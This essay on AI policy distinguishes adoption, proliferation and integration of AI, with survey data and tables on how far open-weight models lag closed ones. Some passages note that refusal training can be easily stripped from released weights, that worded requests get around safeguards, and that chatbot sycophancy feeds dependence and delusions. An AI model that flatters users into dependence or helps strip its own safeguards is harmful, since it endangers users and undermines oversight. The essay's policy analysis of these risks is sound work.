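# Three Meanings of AI Diffusion in Arguments About the Pace of Regulation

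## The argument that law has time, and the word it depends on

Diffusion is the usual word for the spread of a technology after its invention. Economists and sociologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, following hybrid corn across the American Midwest and mobile phones across Europe, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the word from them. It now appears in corporate reports, export regulations and essays on AI policy. It also matters to the dispute over whether legislatures and regulators should write rules for AI before clear evidence of harm exists, or can watch for a while first.

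People who favour waiting often reason from the speed of diffusion. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. AI affects society only as it diffuses.
2. Diffusion is slow.
3. Lawmakers can write, pass and enforce rules within the time that diffusion takes.
4. So rules can wait for evidence of harm, or they can follow the ways people use AI and leave alone the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given moment.

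Different writers supply different steps. For step 1, the best-known recent source is the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists. They hold that AI will affect society gradually and under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did. In a 2025 guide to this thesis, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that benefits and risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, so nobody has to "fret as much about the speed of capability development". The technology publisher O'Reilly ran an essay endorsing a similar premise, that the pace of adoption determines the pace of change. Economists held this view long before. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, a survey of the research, Hall (2004) wrote that it is safe to say that innovation would have little social or economic impact without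 diffusion.

Step 2 rests on history. Hall quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who was struck by the "apparent overall slowness" of diffusion and by how much its rate varied between inventions. The argument relies on the slowness, but the variation is a problem for it, because a slow average across past inventions does not determine the rate for a new one. The Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy* puts the time from first to final use at anywhere from a few months to many years. In the lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will occur "over decades".

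Step 3 compares the speed of diffusion with the speed of lawmaking, but the earlier steps establish only the first. Slow diffusion helps lawmakers only if it takes longer than the legal lead time, which is the time from the start of work on a rule to the date when the rule binds people and officials can enforce it.

On step 4, Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend inaction. In their guide, they warn that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee, and they favour resilience, society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm. Others may infer from their account of slow change that rules can wait, but that inference depends on step 3.

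### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Some legal scholars deny step 3. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" to describe technology changing faster than the law that governs it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that the gap was widening because technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. In his account, legislatures were often gridlocked, agency regulation had become difficult to revise, and courts moved very slowly. Some problems therefore fell under rules written for an older technology, and others had no meaningful oversight. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant added that regulators had traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raised questions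 of privacy and autonomy that lay outside their remit.

The British scholar David Collingridge had described a related difficulty in a 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but cannot predict its social consequences. Later they can see the consequences, but the technology has become part of economic and social life, and changing it is slow and expensive. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the core of his argument: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control is lost because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form around it and obstruct reform.

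Britain's nineteenth-century "Red Flag" laws made early motor vehicles travel at walking pace with a person ahead of them. Philip Tomei, in Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025), cites these laws as a safety measure that severely hindered the car. Lawmakers guarded against the danger they could see, a heavy vehicle on a road full of horses and pedestrians. They could hardly have legislated against smog or suburbs where nobody can live without driving. By the time those effects were clear, families had bought houses far from any railway, and whole industries depended on the traffic.

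The dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, though the Technology Liberation Front post treats it as, in a sense, a restatement of that problem. A parliament able to pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but in the early years of a technology it would still not know what to forbid. The argument that law has time is best read as a reply to both difficulties. If a technology spreads slowly, there should be a long middle period in which its effects have begun to show but its users have not yet come to depend on it. Lawmakers could then act on evidence without causing too much disruption.

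### Rogers's account of how innovations spread

Much of the vocabulary comes from Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who began by studying rural life and published the first edition of his main book in 1962. The third edition, *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), defines diffusion as a kind of communication in which news of an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation is any object, practice or idea that seems new to the people concerned.

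Rogers distinguished adoption from diffusion. Adoption is one person's decision to take up an innovation, while diffusion, as *Adoption of Precision Farming Tools* summarises the theory, is that process across a whole population over time. Trahan (2024), in *Diffusion of innovations*, lists the stages an individual passes through. For example, a farmer hears of a new seed and learns how it works, forms an opinion of it, decides to use it, plants it, and then looks for confirmation that the decision was right. People adopt an innovation more readily if it has five attributes: it is clearly better than what it replaces, fits with existing habits and norms, is simple, is easy to try, and has results that others can see.

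The share of eventual users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as the last reluctant people adopt. The Economics Observatory gives two reasons for the gradual rise. Few people know about a new technology at the start, and each user spreads knowledge to others. People also differ in what they can gain or afford, so each fall in price or improvement in quality brings in another group. Hall adds that even people who know about a technology and could pay for it may sensibly wait, because they are choosing between adopting now and adopting later. Much of the money and time, including time spent learning, must be spent at the start and can't be recovered, while the benefits are uncertain, so there is value in waiting to see.

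The theory has known weaknesses. The National Academies' *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) found that Rogers's basic model works well for individuals but is inadequate when the adopter is an organisation. Hall notes that Rogers implicitly assumed that neither the innovation nor the technology it replaces changes over time. Rosenberg objected that new technologies improve as users report back, and that old ones often improve in response to the competition, as sailing ships did when steamships appeared. The objection applies with some force to AI products, which their makers revise every few months.

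Economists place diffusion at the end of a sequence that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter. Invention produces an idea, innovation turns it into a usable product, and diffusion spreads the product among users. Rogers's distinction adds a step before diffusion, in which users adopt the product one after another, and diffusion is the cumulative result. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the sequence with law firms. A new large language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when firms take up the tool in large numbers.

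Every stage after the invention in this sequence concerns products and their users. Rivals who copy the invention get little attention, and only as suppliers. The Economics Observatory discusses them under patents and trade secrets, because copying lowers prices and so brings in more users. Treating rivals this way leaves out very little that matters for refrigerators, but it leaves out more when a single user could use the invention to harm other people.

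### Three meanings

Writers on AI use "diffusion" for at least three processes, and it helps to give each its own name.

*Adoption* is people or firms starting to use AI. Its measures are how many use it, how often and for how long.

*Proliferation* is the spread of a given AI capability to more actors, whether or not they use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes one way this happens, called the access effect. As chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford to do it. A developer can also cause proliferation immediately by publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can then download and run the model, which is called an open-weight model.

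*Integration* means reorganising workflows, institutions and rules so that they depend on AI. A firm has adopted AI if its staff occasionally consult a chatbot, but it has integrated AI once it has changed its staffing, procedures and contracts so much that it could not easily go back.

Deployment, which means making a capability available in a product, is different from all of these. Companies can deploy a feature to millions of people overnight and find that hardly anyone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this point in their guide, under the heading "deployment is not diffusion".

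If one company trains a model that can search a large body of computer code for flaws an intruder could exploit, and keeps that model in-house, the invention exists but has not spread.

Suppose the company now sells a service that checks code for flaws. Customers must prove that they own the code they submit, and the service returns a repair without explaining how to attack the flaw. Programmers sign up in large numbers, so adoption rises steeply, but the dangerous capability does not proliferate because no customer gains the ability to break into somebody else's system. If the company dropped these restrictions and let customers point the model at any target, every new account would count as proliferation as well as potential adoption.

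Suppose instead that the company sells nothing, and a rival publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Very few people download it, so a survey of AI use would show no change, and software firms would carry on as before. But a capability that only two developers had is now available to anyone with suitable hardware, including criminal groups. If one such group runs the model, the effect on a hospital's network may be severe.

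Integration can lag behind adoption. The software firms that bought the checking service may receive its reports quickly but handle them as they always have. An engineer reads each one, a committee meets monthly to approve repairs, and customers install the update when they get round to it, so the reports pile up. Later the same firms may rebuild the process so that repairs go out automatically, insurers may demand a scan before they write a policy, and public buyers may require one in their contracts. Much of the software industry would then depend on the tool, even if nobody new had started using it or obtained the capability. Integration requires some adoption first, but beyond that minimum, any of these processes can speed up while the others stand still.

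The separation matters for Collingridge's dilemma. Evidence about a technology's ordinary effects accumulates largely with adoption, because people have to use the technology before anyone can observe the results. The entrenchment Collingridge feared, with jobs and habits built around the technology, comes with integration. If integration lags well behind adoption, lawmakers get their useful middle period. Proliferation can remove that period, because a developer can release a model's parameters before many people have used the model or much evidence exists. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release is irreversible and gives up any control over the parameters.

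### One word in three kinds of document

Official and scholarly publications use "diffusion" in their titles in these different senses. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), which accompanies the company's Global AI Diffusion Report, measures adoption, as the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during the period. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts as much towards that share as someone who works with an AI system all day. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by the company's researchers Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes how the estimates are made by scaling up records of activity on Windows computers to each country's population. It uses "diffusion", "adoption" and "usage" interchangeably.

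The US government used "diffusion" differently, in a rule about who could build or hold powerful models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presents the rule, which was issued in January 2025 and controlled exports of advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The bureau later told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The bureau wrote of the "responsible diffusion and use of AI", treating diffusion and use as separate, and said it aimed in part to reduce risks from "unchecked proliferation". A country could rise in Microsoft's ranking by using chatbots run from data centres abroad, without receiving any of the chips or model weights that the rule covered.

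Economists use "diffusion" to mean uptake across a whole economy. Hall defines it as the process by which individuals and firms adopt a new technology or replace an older one with it, which is close to Microsoft's sense. But much of economists' interest is in what firms must change before they benefit from the technology. Tomei's essay in Arena Magazine attributes the main delay to these changes, because firms often have to redesign themselves from the ground up, and inventing a better process takes longer than inventing the machine.

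The historical evidence for step 2 comes from this economic literature. It concerns farmers deciding whether to buy a tractor and managers deciding how to lay out a factory, so it bears on adoption and integration. It doesn't measure how long a criminal group must wait for a flaw-finding model that only one company has today. Inferring from this evidence that the group's wait will also be long is equivocation, because "diffusion" has one meaning in the premise and another in the conclusion.

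## User adoption: how many people use AI, and how much

Adoption is the easiest to measure of the processes that people call diffusion, and by 2026 pollsters, economists and AI companies were all measuring it. In August 2026 about three in five working-age Americans said they used generative AI, but its use took up only about one working hour in twenty. People who call adoption fast tend to cite how many people use AI, while those who call it slow tend to cite how much they use it.

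### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, turned the S-shaped curve into an equation that forecasters still apply to new products:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of a product's eventual users who have adopted it by time t. It rises from 0 at launch to 1 when all of them have adopted, and dF/dt is the speed at which it rises. The factor 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt, and p + qF is the rate at which they do so. This rate has two parts because Bass thought people adopt for two reasons. Some respond to advertising or news regardless of what other people do, and p, the coefficient of innovation, measures that response. Others copy existing users, and Bass multiplied q, the coefficient of imitation, by F because this influence grows with the number of users.

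At launch there is nobody to copy, so the equation reduces to dF/dt = p. As the number of users grows, qF overtakes p and the curve steepens. Growth peaks a little before the halfway point, then slows because fewer people are left to adopt. Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann reviewed applications of the model in 1990 and found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, with time in years. At those values, under 4% of eventual users have adopted after one year and about 15% after three. If p were 0.15 and q stayed the same, the shares would be about 17% and 52%.

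A free chatbot that runs on phones people already own should have a high p. Someone who read about ChatGPT in December 2022 could try it within minutes, whereas someone who read about the IBM personal computer in 1981 needed the money and a reason to buy one. Imitation is also quicker, since a friend can send a link. In their guide in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how people adopted the internet more gradually in the 1990s. The price of a computer put them off at first, they practiced at work or at a friend's house, and by the time they bought a machine they already had some experience. With AI, new capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, although it feels dramatically faster.

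In the model, F counts each person once, when they start using the product, regardless of how much they use it afterwards. The eventual number of users is also an estimate, and early data fit many different values equally well.

### From access to hours

User adoption has at least five measures: how many people have access to AI, how many use it at all, how often, for how many hours, and whether they use its strongest features.

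Access is the loosest of these measures, because almost anyone online can open a free chatbot. Counting only access through an employer is narrower, but it undercounts users. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a poll of Americans. Among people who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it to help with work, but only about 18% said their job provided a chatbot. Many were evidently using free or personal accounts.

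The most detailed American source on how many people use generative AI at all is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. It draws on an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, weighted to represent the country. In August 2026, 60.8% of these adults used generative AI, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives a similar figure for individuals, 62% in May.

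Microsoft's estimate for the United States is far lower. Its report for the second quarter of 2026, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软报告* ("Microsoft report", 2026), put use at 33.0% of working-age Americans and 18.8% of working-age people worldwide. The worldwide figure had risen by one percentage point in a quarter. The gap between richer and poorer countries had widened slightly, with use at 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the global South.

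Much of the difference must come from how use is measured. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft has to infer phone use from its Windows records. Microsoft counts anyone who visits any of 19 AI tools even once in a quarter, yet its US figure is well below what pollsters find for a single week. This suggests that Microsoft misses many people who use AI only on their phones.

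The global figure of 18.8% also looks low. The world has a little over five billion people of working age, so 18.8% is about a billion, but OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September. The two counts are not quite comparable, since OpenAI's may include teenagers, pensioners and people with two accounts. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, instead counts unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. Across the countries in the OECD's AI partnership, average use rose from roughly 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later. This method leaves out AI inside other software, which is increasingly important to businesses.

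Frequency of use is harder to measure. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI in early March, and half reported using an AI service in the past week (*Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). The share reporting use on six or more days a week rose from 8% in that poll to 19% in another that Ipsos (2026) conducted on July 10–19 and published in August. That is a large increase for four months, and two polls are weak evidence for it. The monthly survey that Epoch AI began in October cannot directly extend the comparison, because it puts everyone who used AI on five or more days into one group (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

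Other pollsters mostly agree that use is becoming more frequent. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily personal use rising from 14% of American adults in April 2025 to 21% in November. Edison Research (2026) found that weekly chatbot use rose from 52% to 65% between February and May 2026. However, a polling firm working with Epoch AI found that the share of registered voters who used AI at least once or twice a week was almost flat from June to November 2025, at 37% to 39%.

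The surveys agree much less about the level of use. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) put daily use at 24% of all adults in February, three times the March Ipsos figure for use on six or more days a week. Wording may account for part of this difference, since someone who uses a chatbot every working day might call that daily use but would not report using it six days a week. Estimates of daily use at work also differ. NORC found 23% using AI professionally every day in November 2025, while Gallup, surveying 23,717 employees the following February, found 13%, as Tech Newsday reported in *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

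Time spent using AI is the closest measure of how much it has entered people's lives. Between March and November 2025, the average ChatGPT user's daily time in the app rose only about 6%, to 17 minutes, while the average for Google's Gemini more than doubled, to 11 minutes, according to Epoch AI. The Harvard University tracker estimates that Americans spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2026.

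Two of the tracker's figures give a rough estimate of how much of their working time AI users spend with it. If the 5.3% of hours belongs entirely to the 40.5% of workers who use AI for work, they spend 5.3 ÷ 40.5, or about 13%, of their working time with it. In a 40-hour week, that is a little over five hours. The calculation assumes that users and other workers work the same hours on average. If users worked 10% longer than the average worker, their share would be about 12%. The result is also an average over people who use AI with very different frequency. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 10% of workers used AI every workday and another 17% used it on only some days of the week.

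Use of the strongest features has lagged furthest behind. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Use rose when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a switch that chose the model automatically. This product decision increased the use of an existing capability without requiring new users.

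Price is another barrier. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that free accounts usually get much weaker models, or tight limits on the best ones. By contrast, software developers who pay by the amount of text processed moved nearly all of their use of Anthropic's models to the newest one within two months. There are also signs of deeper use in ordinary jobs. In July 2026, one in five workers told Epoch AI that AI now did all or nearly all of a task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor, most often data analysis.

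### The comparison with personal computers

The economists behind the tracker made the best-known case that adoption is fast, comparing technologies from the date each first had a mass-market version. A St. Louis Fed article, also titled *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, dates the personal computer from August 1981, when IBM released its PC, and the internet from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down the network it had run. Generative AI had reached nearly 40% of American adults under 65 by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The Harvard Gazette (2024) compared this with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three, the earliest point for which the researchers had PC data.

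AI's lead was smaller at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming first concluded in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that workers had taken up AI as fast as the PC, but the version published in 2026 says they took it up faster. The tracker now reports that AI reached similar levels at work in a third of the time, though it bases this on a figure of about 44%, slightly above its latest estimate of 40.5%. Epoch AI found that 34% of registered voters aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week, roughly the share of that age group who were online in 2007, twelve years after the internet's starting date.

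A cruder comparison, which has probably reached more people, is a chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the other products faced obstacles that ChatGPT did not. Facebook was of little use until a user's friends had joined, Netflix required a subscription, and Spotify was invitation-only at first. They also think two months is too short to reveal anything about the difficult parts of diffusion, such as people changing how they work.

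The Bass model supports their point. In the first weeks F is close to zero, so growth depends almost entirely on p. The chart therefore shows little more than how many curious people had heard of a free website, and it can't be used to predict how strong imitation will be or where the curve will level off.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that growth then slowed, with ChatGPT apparently going only from 100 million to 200 million users a year later. Later figures weaken that point. Growth did slow after the early rush, but according to Epoch AI, ChatGPT later went from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August, a month before Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide.

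Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to the PC comparison are more serious. They argue that it ignores cost and intensity, since a computer was a large expense in the early 1980s and people who bought one were likely to use it a lot. Fortune (2024) reported that Narayanan called the first version of the paper a "hype case study" when it appeared. The 40% would include anyone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month, and the paper itself estimated that only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours were AI-assisted. In later slides, Narayanan uses the same range under the heading "Adoption happens at human speed" and converts it into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is equivalent to assuming that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive.

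The economists' estimates have since changed considerably:

| Period | Source | Adults 18–64 using generative AI | Workers using it for work | Share of work hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Harvard Gazette; Fortune | nearly 40% | 28% | 0.5–3.5% |
| Late 2024, first estimate | Bick and colleagues | nearly 40% | 23% in the previous week | 1–5% |
| Late 2024, revised | *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* | 45% | 27% in the previous week | 1–7% |
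| August 2026 | Harvard University | 60.8% | 40.5% | 5.3% |

The latest share of hours is above the top of the range Narayanan quoted. Under Narayanan's assumption about productivity, it would imply a gain of about 1.3 percentage points, and workers report saving time equal to 2.1% of all hours. Five hours a week is also much more use than generating one limerick a month. The old range is therefore no longer good evidence that people who use AI at work barely use it.

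The change since 2024 is less certain. If the true share in August 2024 was 3.5%, hours have grown by about half, roughly in line with the number of workers using AI, and the average user spends little more time on it than before. If the share was 0.5%, hours have grown tenfold and each user's time about sevenfold. The revised range for late 2024 includes the new figure, so the hours data alone are not enough to prove a rise, but a rise seems very likely because many more people now use AI at work.

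The objection about intensity is weaker than it was, but it still has some force. Nearly 95% of American working time involves no generative AI. A fair comparison with the PC would also need the hours that people spent at their computers in 1984, and the economists compare only shares of people. The objection about cost does not change the number of people using AI now. A low price helps to explain why AI spread quickly, and it is a good reason not to infer from rapid uptake that the economy will change just as quickly.

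### Harms that need only a user

Some harms depend almost entirely on user adoption. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the clearest case. Somebody who turns to a chatbot for company every evening, and gradually stops seeing friends, needs only an account, some free time and a model that can hold a conversation, which need not be among the most capable. This can happen before employers redesign jobs or hospitals and schools change their procedures. Figures on AI use at work don't capture it, because it happens at home.

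Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they mention AI companions and the results of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. One result is "AI psychosis", an informal term for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. They write that people had long expected chatbots to cause some kind of mental health problem, by analogy with social media, but that the particular forms surprised most observers. This is the difficulty Collingridge described, except that the evidence arrives at the same time as the harm, because researchers learn about dependence from people who are already dependent.

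With this many users, even a very rare harm affects a lot of people. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 weekly users became seriously dependent. That would be 120,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, yet a poll of 2,000 adults would probably not include any of them. Most of the surveys also miss teenagers, because they interview only adults.

Such harms do not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of users. Dependence is presumably concentrated among the heaviest users, and an average of 17 minutes a day reveals little about them. Most people use chatbots for more ordinary purposes. In Epoch AI's 2025 poll, 58% of recent users had looked up information and 32% had sought help with writing, although 30% had asked for advice. The harm can also grow even when adoption does not. If a company makes its model more flattering, every existing user gets the new version, and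 some may grow more attached to it.

Other harms follow the same pattern. A patient may take a chatbot's wrong advice and put off seeing a doctor, or a pupil may hand in essays that a chatbot wrote and never learn to write one. Slow change inside firms and public bodies gives lawmakers no extra time to deal with these harms, because their timing depends on when large numbers of people start using chatbots, which has already happened in the United States.

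## Proliferation: how many actors can obtain a given capability

If a few actors could do serious damage with a capability, the number of actors able to obtain it matters more than the number of people using AI. In 2026, capabilities that only a few companies had at first were usually available to anyone with suitable hardware three to seven months later.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

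Pilz and colleagues describe the cost of training with a short model. A developer invests i dollars in computing power. The price of chips determines how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and the quality of the training methods determines the performance those operations yield, p = f_a(b). Together:

p = f(i), where f(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as accuracy on a test. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solve coding problems, and it may appear abruptly once performance passes some level. f rises over time as chips and methods improve.

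The access effect is the fall in the investment needed to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a company spending the same sum every year gets a better model each year.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold in four years, or roughly 3.8-fold a year. At the same rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million after one year, $7 million after two and $0.5 million after four. A small business could then borrow enough to pay for a capability that only governments and very large companies can afford today.

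The trends that Pilz and colleagues report for chips and algorithms roughly account for this fall. AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over four years. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for this level of accuracy every nine months, which gives a factor of about 40 over the same period. Together they give a factor of about 160, which is close to 200. Most of the saving therefore came from better algorithms, whose spread is much harder for a government to stop than a shipment of chips.

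Leading developers keep advancing while others catch up. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The investor reaches capability X first, followed by the company and eventually the individual, but by then the investor has gone well beyond X. In practice, the leaders have also raised their budgets. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4, released in 2023. Followers catch up fully only where extra performance stops being useful, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

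A company that wants to sell the best model cares how far it is behind the leader, but someone who wants to break into a clinic's ten-year-old software only needs a model that is good enough. That model will remain good enough even as better ones appear, unless the clinic improves its defences.

For language models, the published training costs are older and rougher. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the price fell about 3.2-fold a year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 used by 2024. Frontier developers have since become reluctant to publish how much computation they use.

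Prices for running models are easier to find. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier and performed about as well on short cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. That is a 45-fold drop in five months, far faster than the fall in training costs, but the comparison uses advertised prices, which include each company's profit margin, and leaves out tasks on which either model was unreliable. Opus 4.6 cost only about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

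### Ways around the cost of training

Pilz and colleagues initially assume in their model that actors can use only the AI systems they train themselves. But most actors never train any, and they have several ways to obtain a capability that someone else paid to develop.

Publishing a model's weights spares everyone else the cost of training it, but they must still pay to run it, which can be expensive. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026). Even at half a byte each, these fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so anyone who wants to run the model needs to own or rent a cluster of specialised chips. However, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers there found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

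A developer that publishes the weights also gives up the safeguards that require it to run the model, such as monitoring and blocking requests and closing accounts. A model trained to refuse harmful requests still does so after release, though AISI says that people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. Some models rarely refuse even without such changes. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

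With paid access, the customer rents the capability and the developer keeps control. How much this adds to proliferation depends on how well the safeguards work, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can get around many of them with carefully worded requests. The price is rarely an obstacle. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026, it charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

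A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Over the autumn, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation and OpenAI published its first report on countering it. Chinese companies then released no flagship model for two months, which led to suspicion, as the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face for Chinese models?"). Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own architectural changes, and 佘 treats the release of K3.1 Pro despite the new defences as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying.

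It is a counterexample to that strong claim, but copying may still have helped. Maier observes that Moonshot's announcement gave no information about training data, so outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed to the improvement. If distillation does matter, a closed model's capabilities begin to spread as soon as its developer sells access to it, even if nobody else gets the weights.

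The remaining route is theft of model weights, and Pilz and colleagues mention competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Weights have also spread through leaks. In 2023 Meta gave its Llama model to researchers who asked for it, and within a week someone had put it online.

### How far open-weight models lag

Analysts can time proliferation most easily when it happens through open weights, because both the release and the model's test scores are public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own general index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies the method to an index of cybersecurity skills.

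Some of AISI's own cybersecurity tests are short tasks that need a particular skill. Others are "ranges", simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. After its July analysis, AISI tested K3.1 Pro on new ranges for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

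| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January, on average | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
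| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Long simulated attacks, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The last lag runs from June, when Claude Mythos 5 came out, to November, when Moonshot published the weights.

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from when the lag was measured. Barry's estimate appeared on October 16 and concerned GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4. A lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. For example, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3.

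Results also depend on the ability being tested. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI treats the ranges it uses to test long attacks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. Moonshot also deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing security-related material from the training data for the open release. On the company's internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, the model solved 81.0% of the tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained with the material, Maier reports. Such filtering may explain a little of the extra lag in cybersecurity, but the filtered model is still very capable, and the figures come from the company itself.

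The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmark. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, covered 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, deliberately or not, in which case the shorter lags understate how far behind open-weight models are.

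For misuse, the best guide is how well the strongest open-weight model performs on the dangerous ability itself, so the cybersecurity figures are more useful than the overall ones. They could still overstate or understate the lag. AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between a capability first existing and its open release can be longer than any of these lags.

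### The case for nonproliferation, and Toner's alternative

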